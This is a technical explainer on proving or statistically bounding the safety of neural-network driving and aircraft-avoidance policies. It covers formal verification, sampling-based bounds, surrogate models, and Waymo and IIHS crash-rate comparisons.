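Researchers cut the network at one of its last layers, where a few numbers summarise the image, and verified only the part after the cut. To express "the road bends to the right", they used human-labelled images to train a small classifier that takes the same numbers and outputs yes or no.

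They then ran the training images through the network and recorded the range of every unit's output at the cut. If a unit's output had always been between −0.1 and 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it would stay there. Together these ranges form an envelope that contains all the layer's recorded outputs. The solver looked for a point inside the envelope where the classifier outputs yes and the network steers far left.

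Recording each unit's range separately often made the envelope too large. If two units always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, their separate ranges still allow one to be at 1 while the other is at 0. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units, which rules out such combinations.

An envelope built from recorded images may not contain every image the car will encounter. The proof therefore holds only for images inside the envelope, and a monitor has to check each new image as the car drives. The monitor only raises a warning, and deciding what the car should do next is a separate problem.

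The classifier is a weaker point. If it misses a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, and the monitor won't flag it as long as the image stays within the envelope. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier outputs no. They claim the property only with probability 1 − γ. If γ is 1%, one image in a hundred shows a bend that the proof doesn't cover. γ also depends on the road. Their data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes, and the classifier may well miss more bends on a mountain road.

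With these conditions, they could prove that the network never steers far left in a right-hand bend, but not that it never steers straight ahead, which would also take the car off the road. They suspected that the network itself was the cause.

They also tried to train a classifier for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, but it did little better than chance, probably because the last layers keep only what the network needs for its output, which apparently didn't include the position of other vehicles. So for this camera network they could not even state the property that the fortiss group had checked in 2017.

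A much narrower option is to check the network on inputs from a single recorded moment. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues examined a policy that parks a simulated Audi using 61 laser distances and some signals from the car. They took one moment from each of three successful parking runs and defined two dangerous outputs for each, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn between two parked cars. Using Marabou, a widely used verification tool, they confirmed that the network produced none of the six dangerous outputs.

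With the inputs fixed, however, the network has only one output, so running it once would have given the same answer. The definitions of danger were also narrow. One required a throttle of at least 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so 0.89 would have passed. Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the laser distances and repeated the check 1,000 times for each noise level. The network produced one of the dangerous outputs in up to 11% of cases. These results come from samples, and the researchers leave proofs over whole ranges of inputs to future work.

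### A proved property and a crash

Even a proof over the right inputs doesn't show that the car is safe. The two-unit network above always commands braking of at least 5 m/s² when the gap is 10 to 15 m and the closing speed is 10 to 12 m/s. Suppose the gap is 10 m, the closing speed is 12 m/s, and the car in front holds its speed. The network commands its maximum braking of 6 m/s², which satisfies the proved bound. But the car needs a gap of 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 m to slow to the speed of the car in front, so it hits that car at a relative speed of about 5 m/s.

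The car cannot brake any harder under the current limit, so safety depends on how it got into that situation, and therefore on the network's earlier outputs and on traffic. The proved property can hold whether or not the car crashes. It holds when the car approaches another that is steadily driving 10 m/s slower, where the network starts braking at 20 m and the car avoids a collision. It also holds when the car approaches a stationary queue at 30 m/s, where the network starts braking at 60 m, although the car needs 75 m to stop even at full braking.

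A real example is ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a large table, which a later proposal replaced with 45 small networks. These networks became a standard test for verification tools. A typical property to check is that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The 2026 competition still included 186 problems of this kind, and tools had less than two minutes for each.

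Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed whole encounters between two aircraft. They started from the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. If this search reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range, there is a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

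They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the search finite, then refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also failed. The networks failed even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Most earlier work on these networks had checked only open-loop properties, which do not rule out such failures.

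The search needed a model of the other aircraft, but about the simplest possible model was enough because the aim was to find failures. A proof of safety would also have to cover intruders that turn.

### Planners with millions of weights

Engineers can include the ego vehicle's physics in a proof without modeling other road users. The verification tool then calculates the car's reachable set step by step, but each step's overestimate carries into the next, and large networks add more. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, say that this kind of analysis works for controllers with at most a few hundred units. In one of their tests, a planner with 756 units kept its robot within a small area, but the calculated reachable set grew without limit.

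Generative planners are much larger, often with millions of weights. They learn the distribution of good paths from examples and sample a new path from it each time, much as an image generator produces pictures. Some researchers verify a small surrogate network instead and use samples to estimate how much it differs from the planner. Nath and colleagues leave the planner unverified and prove a property of the controller that follows its plans.

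The controller is a network with fewer than 100 units, arranged in most tests as two layers of eight. At each step it receives the robot's distance from the next few points of the plan and corrects the error. For a fixed plan, the tool calculates the set of states the robot could reach from any starting state in a small region, under any disturbance up to a given size. If that set stays clear of the obstacles and ends at the goal, the plan goes into a library.

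When the robot has to move, the large planner proposes a new plan as usual, but the robot follows the closest plan in the library instead. The unverified network can therefore influence only which of the verified plans the robot takes.

A larger library resembles the planner more closely. If each draw has probability p of landing close enough to the plan the planner will later propose, then after C draws the library contains a good match with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). With p = 5%, 93 draws give a probability of at least 99%. The formula assumes that no disturbances occur and that plans near the proposed one can also pass the safety check.

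Nath and colleagues tested the method on simulated wheeled robots and quadcopters, and on one real wheeled robot. For one simulated quadcopter, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller corrected errors. The plans in the library were proved safe from every starting state in the region. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, drew the paths for another task, only 16% of 50 attempts succeeded without the library.

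They also compared the proof with a million simulated runs of another quadcopter, which produced seven collisions with an obstacle. The calculated set overlapped the obstacle straight away, so the plan would not have entered the library. Because the set was an outer approximation, though, the overlap alone did not prove that a collision was possible.

These proofs require equations for how the robot moves and a known limit on the disturbances. In some tests, a second network had learned these equations from data, so the proof applies to the learned equations. The real robot stayed within its calculated set, but the test covered only a few runs.

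The method is also slow. Calculating the reachable set for five seconds of a quadcopter's flight in three dimensions took 36 minutes, and the result covered only starting positions within 10 cm of a chosen point. Developers would have to build a car's library in advance, and it isn't clear how large it would need to be for ordinary streets.

For driving, the biggest difficulty is that the obstacles stood still in every test and the proof took their positions as given. Nath and colleagues can check stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles in about 0.12 seconds, so a car could in principle repeat the check several times a second as traffic moved. But each check would use the other cars' positions at that moment. Proving a five-second plan safe requires knowing everywhere those cars could be during the next five seconds, and neither the planner nor the controller contains that information.

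## What can sampled runs prove about a policy treated as a black box?

A planner with millions of weights is too large for a proof of its closed-loop behaviour, but it is easy to run. Engineers who treat a policy as a black box put it in a situation, let it drive and record what happens. They don't need access to the weights or equations for the car, and the same statistical methods apply to a network of any size.

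### The bound from clean runs

Suppose engineers draw every run independently from the same distribution of situations. Let V be the policy's violation probability, here the chance that a new run contains a collision. A single run is clean with probability 1 − V, so M runs are all clean with probability (1 − V)^M. If V were greater than ε, that probability would be less than

(1 − ε)^M ≤ e^(−εM)

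Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/β)/M

After M clean runs, engineers can therefore claim with confidence 1 − β that V is at most ln(1/β)/M. For 99.9% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 6.9, so about 690 clean runs give a bound of 1%. Weng, Capito and colleagues use the slightly sharper form M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε) for a bound of ε in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021). They calculate that a bound of 0.1% at 99% confidence takes 4,603 runs.

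Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of runs needed, but lowering the bound on the violation probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by 100.

A few violations don't make the runs useless. If k of the M runs contain a collision, the bound is the largest e for which

Σ (M choose j) eʲ (1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k violations when each run has probability e of a violation. For any larger e, this probability would be below β.

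| Violations seen | Runs needed for a bound of 1% at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 688 |
| 1 | 920 |
| 2 | 1,119 |
| 5 | about 1,640 |
| 10 | about 2,410 |

These figures assume that the engineers chose the policy before they drew the runs. If they fix the policy after a collision and replay the same 688 situations, a clean result proves little, because they have fitted the policy to the test. Drawing new situations after each fix avoids this, but each unsafe version still has up to a 0.1% chance of passing. If a team tests 100 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes may be nearly 10%.

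### Fresh samples or the same ones twice

The statistics become harder when engineers also use the samples to design something. Suppose they run a system 3,000 times, record where it ends up and draw the smallest shape that contains all 3,000 end states. This shape is an estimate of the reachable set. Because they drew it to fit the samples, they can't also count those samples as 3,000 clean tests of it.

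In scenario optimisation, as described in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), engineers minimise a cost while satisfying one constraint for each sampled scenario. The bound on the probability of violating a constraint depends on the number of variables they can adjust. The basic result requires a convex problem, roughly one in which any mixture of two permissible solutions is also permissible. The result holds for every distribution of scenarios, according to *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020).

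Only a few samples determine the solution, and how many depends on the number of variables. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) reports that a convex problem with d variables, all of them needed, typically has d such samples. The resulting bound is the same as for an independent test with d − 1 violations. For a bound of 1%, engineers need 688 samples with one variable and 920 with two. The first figure is the same as for a test of a finished design with no violations.

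Finding the smallest shape that encloses a set of points is often a non-convex problem. An older approach, called wait-and-judge, solves the problem and then counts the samples that determined the solution. It identifies them by removing every sample in turn and solving the problem again, so 3,000 samples require solving it 3,000 more times.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends the much simpler approach of using some of the samples to draw the shape and the rest to test it. Since the test samples had no influence on the shape, the formula for k violations applies directly.

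One comparison of the two approaches used a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a system that can behave chaotically. Both approaches had 3,000 samples and a β of one in a billion. Drawing the shape from 1,500 samples and testing it on the other 1,500 gave a bound of 0.018 on the violation probability in 10 to 15 seconds. Wait-and-judge gave a bound of 0.035 in about 22 minutes. The two shapes were about the same size, so the better bound did not come from a larger shape.

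For a quadcopter with six state variables, the best split gave 0.019 in under a minute, compared with 0.051 in about five and a half hours.

The bound depends on how the samples are split between drawing the shape and testing it. When Dietrich and colleagues drew the oscillator's shape from only 10 samples, the shape missed most of the other samples, and the bound was 0.776. When they kept only 10 samples for testing, the shape was good, but ten tests are too few to prove much, and the bound was 0.874. They also picked the best of nine splits after seeing the results, which multiplies β by at most nine and hardly matters when β is one in a billion.

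The main drawback of a separate test is that it uses up samples. This is a serious problem when each sample is a drive on a real road, but engineers can usually generate more in a simulator.

### A small network in place of the whole system

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) used scenario optimisation to verify LAV, a complete driving system. LAV ranked third at the time on the leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They tested it in ten cases, made up of five traffic scenarios at two locations each.

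Each case has about a dozen parameters. Eight describe the weather, and the others include the other road user's speed and the distance at the start. Let θ be one choice of values for these parameters. The fitness function ρ(θ) is the shortest distance between LAV's car and the other road user at any time during the run. The property to verify is that ρ(θ) is at least 0.1 m for every θ.

Nobody has a formula for ρ, and computing each value takes a full simulation. Li and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate, a network f that predicts ρ(θ) from θ without running LAV. With 100 units in each hidden layer, f is small enough for tools that turn a network into inequalities to search all its inputs.

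The surrogate makes errors, and the proof has to allow for them. Li and colleagues define an error margin λ as the largest difference between f(θ) and ρ(θ) over K sampled runs. They then rely on a standard result from scenario optimisation, in which η plays the role of β:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

This many samples give confidence 1 − η that the surrogate's error on a new θ exceeds λ with probability at most ε. The paper uses ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, so K must be at least 200 × 7.908, which rounds up to 1,582.

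Finally, a verification tool checks whether f(θ) − λ is at least 0.1 m for every θ. If it is, the real distance can fall below 0.1 m only where the surrogate's error exceeds λ, which happens in at most 1% of cases.

The check succeeded in three of the ten cases. For the other seven, Li and colleagues report the surrogate's output at a counterexample, a choice of θ where the check failed.

| Scenario and location | Margin λ | Surrogate's predicted distance at the counterexample |
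|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes, 1 | 6.87 m | 5.49 m |
| Lead car brakes, 2 | 5.42 m | none, verified |
| Pedestrian walks ahead, 1 | 0.71 m | none, verified |
| Pedestrian walks ahead, 2 | 4.22 m | none, verified |
| Other car runs a red light, 1 | 4.69 m | −5.83 m |
| Other car runs a red light, 2 | 2.99 m | −5.08 m |
| Cyclist crosses, 1 | 2.67 m | −0.60 m |
| Pedestrian crosses, 2 | 2.89 m | −1.73 m |
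| Other car cuts in, 1 | 0.40 m | −0.60 m |
| Other car cuts in, 2 | 0.88 m | 0.08 m |

### Do the LAV guarantees hold up?

The formula for K is valid only if the surrogate was already fixed when Li and colleagues drew the K samples, because λ is the formula's only variable. If they had set the margin with the same samples that trained the surrogate, the guarantee would fail. A network with 100 units in each hidden layer has at least 10,000 weights, so it can fit a thousand or so samples very closely and still be far off on new ones.

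Li and colleagues train the surrogate on a growing set of runs and then calculate the margin λ, but they do not state whether the runs used to calculate λ were new. At least some probably were. The training set grew to 1,400 runs, but an attack algorithm chose 100 of them to expose the surrogate's extremes, which leaves 1,300 random runs, fewer than the 1,582 required. Li and colleagues also mention 3,000 runs for a scenario, which would leave 1,600 for calculating λ, just enough. The margins are also several metres, larger than a network with this many weights would usually show on its own training data. They therefore probably used a separate set, but readers have to infer this, and the guarantee depends on it.

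If the set was separate, the formula required more samples than necessary. With a single variable, 688 samples would have been enough to support the same claim.

The discarded runs are a more awkward problem. In two scenarios the margin was suspiciously large at first, over 12 m. Li and colleagues looked at the outliers and found 1 abnormal run out of 3,000 in one scenario and 26 out of 3,000 in the other. In these runs LAV had stopped in the middle of the road for no apparent reason. They removed the runs and retrained the surrogates, and the margins fell to 0.71 m and 2.67 m. (They attribute the second figure to the red-light scenario in the text but list it under the crossing scenario in their results, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

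Scenario optimisation allows engineers to discard samples, but doing so weakens the guarantee. The theorem in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) requires the final solution to violate the discarded constraints. With λ as the only variable, each discarded run counts as one violation in the formula for k violations.

Discarding one run doesn't undermine the 1% bound that Li and colleagues claim, because even if only 1,600 runs set the margin, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.6%. Discarding 26 runs raises the bound to about 1.5% if all 3,000 runs set the margin, and to about 2.9% if only 1,600 did and those included all 26. The 1% claim then doesn't cover runs in which LAV stops for no reason, and nobody can know in advance which runs those are.

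The halts did not hide any collisions. They made the distance to the other road user much larger than the surrogate had predicted, and only distances smaller than predicted threaten the safety claim. A margin that counted only those errors would not have needed any discards. But a car that stops in the middle of the road may well be hit from behind, and such a run still counts as very safe because the property covers only the distance to the other road user in the scenario.

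Li and colleagues also assume that θ determines the whole run, but they describe the halts as random. If LAV can halt in one run and not in another with the same θ, no surrogate whose only input is θ can predict which will happen. The bound still holds as long as the chance events are independent from run to run, because it then covers the combination of θ and chance.

A failed verification doesn't show that LAV is dangerous either. In the first case with a braking lead car, the surrogate predicted a closest distance of 5.49 m at the counterexample, which is comfortable. The check failed only because this distance was less than the 6.87 m margin, and it might have passed with a more accurate surrogate.

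Other counterexamples have impossible values of ρ. If ρ is an ordinary distance, it can't be −5.83 m, so the surrogate must have been wrong by at least 5.83 m at that point, more than the 4.69 m margin. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows errors above the margin in up to 1% of random cases. The verification tool searches for the lowest outputs rather than picking cases at random, and those outputs are often where the surrogate is most wrong. To find out whether a counterexample is a real danger, engineers have to run LAV itself with the same parameters.

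Engineers don't need the surrogate just to show that at most 1% of runs end too close. They could run LAV 688 times in a scenario and count the runs that do. If there were none, they would have the same ε and the same confidence, without a margin that can spoil the result. The surrogate is useful for finding which parameter values cause trouble. Li and colleagues divided the range of each pair of parameters into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and calculated how far the surrogate fell below the limit in each cell. In one cut-in case, LAV did better when the other car was fast and started further away, and no combination of the two distance parameters was safe at every speed of the other car.

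Later work has produced other guarantees of this kind, mostly for simple tasks. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives lower bounds on the probability of safe lane following in CARLA and for a physical car at one-tenth scale. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers two tasks in CARLA: keeping a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h on a straight road, and keeping a distance of between 5 and 15 m. On the second task, one of the proposed methods could not give a valid guarantee at several settings. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most of the CARLA-trained policies it covers come with no formal guarantee.

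### How fast neighbouring runs diverge

If engineers knew how far apart two runs can drift when they start close together, each run would cover a whole neighbourhood of starting states instead of just one. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, learn this from the runs themselves. They look for constants K and γ such that any two runs in the same driving mode, such as cruising or braking, satisfy

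distance at time t ≤ (distance at the start) × K × e^(γt)

For example, if K = 1 and γ = 0.1 per second, two runs that start 1 m apart are at most 2.7 m apart after 10 seconds. So if one simulated run stays more than 2.7 m away from another car throughout those 10 seconds, every run that starts within 1 m of it also avoids that car.

To find the constants, Fan and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the condition into a straight line:

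ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K

Each pair of simulated runs gives one point on a graph for each moment, and the tool looks for the lowest line above all the points. With about 10 training runs, the learned formula was correct for 96% of the points from 1,000 new runs, and with more than 20, for over 99.9%.

Fan and colleagues also prove that ln(1/β)/ε sampled points are enough for the line to hold, with confidence 1 − β, for all but a fraction ε of new points. The proof treats the line as fixed before the points were drawn, but the tool chooses the line to fit them. The correction for this is small because a line has only two variables. By the scenario bound, a 1% violation probability at 99.9% confidence takes 920 independent points instead of 688. A bigger problem is that points from the same run are closely related, so thousands of points from 20 runs provide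 much less evidence than thousands of independent ones.

DryVR verified several manoeuvres within minutes. In one, a car overtakes another that starts about 15 m ahead, and DryVR confirmed that the two are never within 2 m of each other lengthwise and sideways at the same time. When the other car started only 4 to 6.5 m ahead, DryVR found a collision course.

DryVR treats only the motion within each mode as a black box. Engineers have to supply a graph that lists which modes each vehicle can switch to and when. Because the graph also covers the other vehicles, it is a model of traffic. In the overtaking example, the other car can cruise or speed up but can't swerve. The ego vehicle needs such a graph too, and a neural network that outputs a new steering command ten times a second doesn't have one.

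### Training and certifying on the same environments

Holding back samples for testing is wasteful when there are few. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) train a policy on sampled environments and use the same samples to derive a guarantee for new environments. An environment here is everything outside the robot, such as a field of obstacles.

Their method produces a probability distribution P over network weights instead of a single network, and the robot draws its weights from P. Before training, the engineers choose a starting distribution P₀. With N training environments and costs between 0 and 1, the following bound holds with confidence 1 − β:

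expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[ (D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) ]

D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. A policy that has memorised its training environments will usually have moved a long way, which makes the second term larger. Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the whole right-hand side, so P moves away from P₀ only if this lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

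If a collision costs 1 and a clean run costs 0, the expected cost is the violation probability. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the second term is at least 0.066, even if training has not moved P. Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter version of the bound for their final figures, but the guarantees are still modest. A simulated ground robot trained on 1,000 obstacle fields had a guaranteed collision-free rate of 87.9%. For a small drone the guarantee was 88.6%, and the real drone got through 18 of 20 new courses.

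A guarantee that allows a collision in one course out of eight is far too weak for a car. It is also an average over the policies in P, so it doesn't guarantee anything about any single draw of the weights. The method makes most sense where environments are scarce and failures do little harm, as when a robot arm learns to grasp objects. Testing the finished policy on fresh environments is simpler when a simulator can produce another thousand overnight.

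### Why samples cannot give certainty

With enough runs, engineers can push their upper bound on the violation probability as low as they like, but they can't prove that a violation never happens unless they know something about the situations between the sampled ones. A minimal assumption would be a limit on how quickly the outcome changes from one situation to the next, but this helps surprisingly little.

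Suppose each situation is described by d numbers, scaled so that the situations fill a ball of radius 1. Let h(x) be the amount by which a run from situation x breaks the safety limit, for example how many metres too close the car gets, with h(x) = 0 if the run stays within the limit. Suppose also that the engineers know h changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and want to rule out any violation of size γ or more.

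All M runs are clean. Since h can't rise faster than L, it stays below γ within a distance of γ/L from each sampled situation. Each run therefore clears a ball of radius γ/L, which fills a fraction (γ/L)^d of the space of situations. Together the runs clear at most M × (γ/L)^d of the space. If M is smaller than (L/γ)^d, the balls can't cover the whole space, so some situation x₀ lies outside all of them.

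Now imagine a policy whose violations form a spike around x₀:

h(x) = max(0, γ − L × distance from x to x₀)

The spike has height γ and a slope of at most L. h is zero at every sampled situation, so the M runs are identical to those of a policy that never breaks the limit, and no analysis of them can tell the two policies apart. Certainty therefore requires at least (L/γ)^d runs, which is a million if L is ten times γ and there are six dimensions.

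A million simulated runs may be feasible, but that figure is for only six dimensions. The LAV scenarios have a dozen parameters, and at the same ratio they would need a trillion runs, which would take about 32,000 years at one run per second. Weng and colleagues divide the space of situations into a grid and test every cell, and the number of cells grows in the same way.

The bound of 1% from 688 runs is the same in any number of dimensions because it limits only how often violations occur. A rare violation can still be large. Dietrich and colleagues show that a violation probability of ε allows a violation of size L × ε^(1/d) in d dimensions. With ε = 1% and six dimensions, this is 0.46 × L, because a ball that contains 1% of all situations has almost half the radius of the ball that contains them all.

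A driving policy may not have a limit L. If a pedestrian starts half a step further back, the car may go first instead of waiting, and the closest distance jumps. Where L does exist, finding it requires knowing both the policy and how other road users respond. Dietrich and colleagues argue that engineers who know that much can often compute an ordinary outer approximation of the reachable set and don't need the samples.

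### Who chooses the distribution?

Each probabilistic bound above applies to new cases from the same distribution as the samples. In a simulator, somebody has to choose that distribution, which includes the starting positions, the speeds, the weather and everything other road users do after the start.

The earlier example of two cars shows how much depends on this choice. The gap between them is 38 m, and the policy fails when the lead car brakes harder than about 9.1 m/s². Suppose the simulator draws the lead car's braking rate evenly between 2 and 8 m/s². Every run is clean, and after 688 of them the engineers can correctly claim a violation probability of at most 1%. If the simulator instead draws between 2 and 10 m/s², about 11% of runs end in a collision. Both simulators look reasonable, and the statistics are sound in both cases. The engineers could not have learned from the 688 clean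 runs that real drivers sometimes brake at 10 m/s².

In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021), the tester controls all the other road users in the scenario and needs a policy for them. The policy could be a standard model of how people follow the car ahead, random actions, or the worst action available at each moment. The paper notes that worst-case testing gives a different failure rate from random sampling. Either rate matches the failure rate on a real road only if real drivers behave like the test policy.

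Many simulated tests also overestimate the real safety margin because they leave out errors in steering and braking, as the review of policies trained in CARLA points out.

Testing a black-box policy in a simulator still requires a model of traffic. Someone has to write or train the rule g that moves the simulated road users, and the bound on the violation probability holds for that rule. Runs on public roads don't need such a rule, because real drivers supply the distribution, but collisions there are so rare that a few hundred collision-free runs provide almost no information about their probability.

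## Can miles driven on public roads replace a proof?

A fleet of driverless taxis can cover hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, but how much that proves depends mostly on how rare the event in question is.

### How many miles does a claim take?

Suppose crashes of some kind occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The bound from clean runs then holds with miles in place of runs. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below λ, a fleet has to drive this many miles without a crash:

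n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to safety*. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

A fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles. Over that distance it would have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers, and the upper bound on its death rate would be just below the human rate.

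Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate safety, so test drives alone could not do so before release. Ten years later, one fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, but it did so after release, with members of the public in the cars and on the roads around them.

More frequent events take far fewer miles. The table's serious-injury rate is the human benchmark that Waymo publishes on its safety page. The last two rates come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

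| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Police-reported crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Any police-reported crash | 4.06 | 740,000 |

The first row counts people killed, while the others count vehicles in crashes. These units are easy to mix up. As Waymo points out, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing that count with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

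### Waymo's record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. It does not require them to report miles, and only Waymo publishes enough of its mileage for a comparison. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeway driving. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

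| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals follow from the counts and treat the human rates as exact.

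These are the company's own figures, though other researchers can check them against the crash reports at NHTSA. The method has also passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the first 56.7 million miles.

The IIHS study is more independent, although it relies on Waymo's mileage and has not yet been peer reviewed. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, which gives a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

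The results for individual crash types are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so 50 million miles were too few to tell whether the cars did better or worse than people. In the longer record, Waymo reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected from human drivers.

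### Is the comparison fair?

People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while Waymo for years had to report any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

They checked these judgments against the federal data and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Police may get involved in a minor crash because one of the vehicles is a robotaxi. If 16% of the "no"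 cases among Waymo's driverless crashes also involved police, counting all of that 16% as reportable would raise the count from 64 to about 113. The rate would then be 44% below the human one instead of 68%.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all companies with driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, in 44% of those where the car had occupants, and in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

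Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Based on Jang's numbers, if every driverless car had carried someone, injury crashes might have been 0.44/0.28 ≈ 1.6 times as frequent, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

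The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that this is how people really drive, and that the comparison measures the effect of replacing them. It also cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with a tougher group, people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

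The choice of human benchmark matters more than any of this in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries, but that accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS method. It seems safe to say that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same streets, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

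None of this applies to other companies. Jang can include them only by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a company could have the same mix even if its cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers.

### New software, new cities

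Many policies drove the 271.3 million miles, because Waymo keeps updating its software and hardware. Waymo defends pooling the miles by arguing that smaller groups give less precise results, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release, since an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had.

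A single version of the software doesn't drive many miles. Waymo's total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet now drives about 17 million miles a month. A version used for a month can provide good evidence on injury crashes, and just enough evidence on serious injury crashes if it has none. To get enough evidence on deaths, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for over 16 months and have no deaths in that time.

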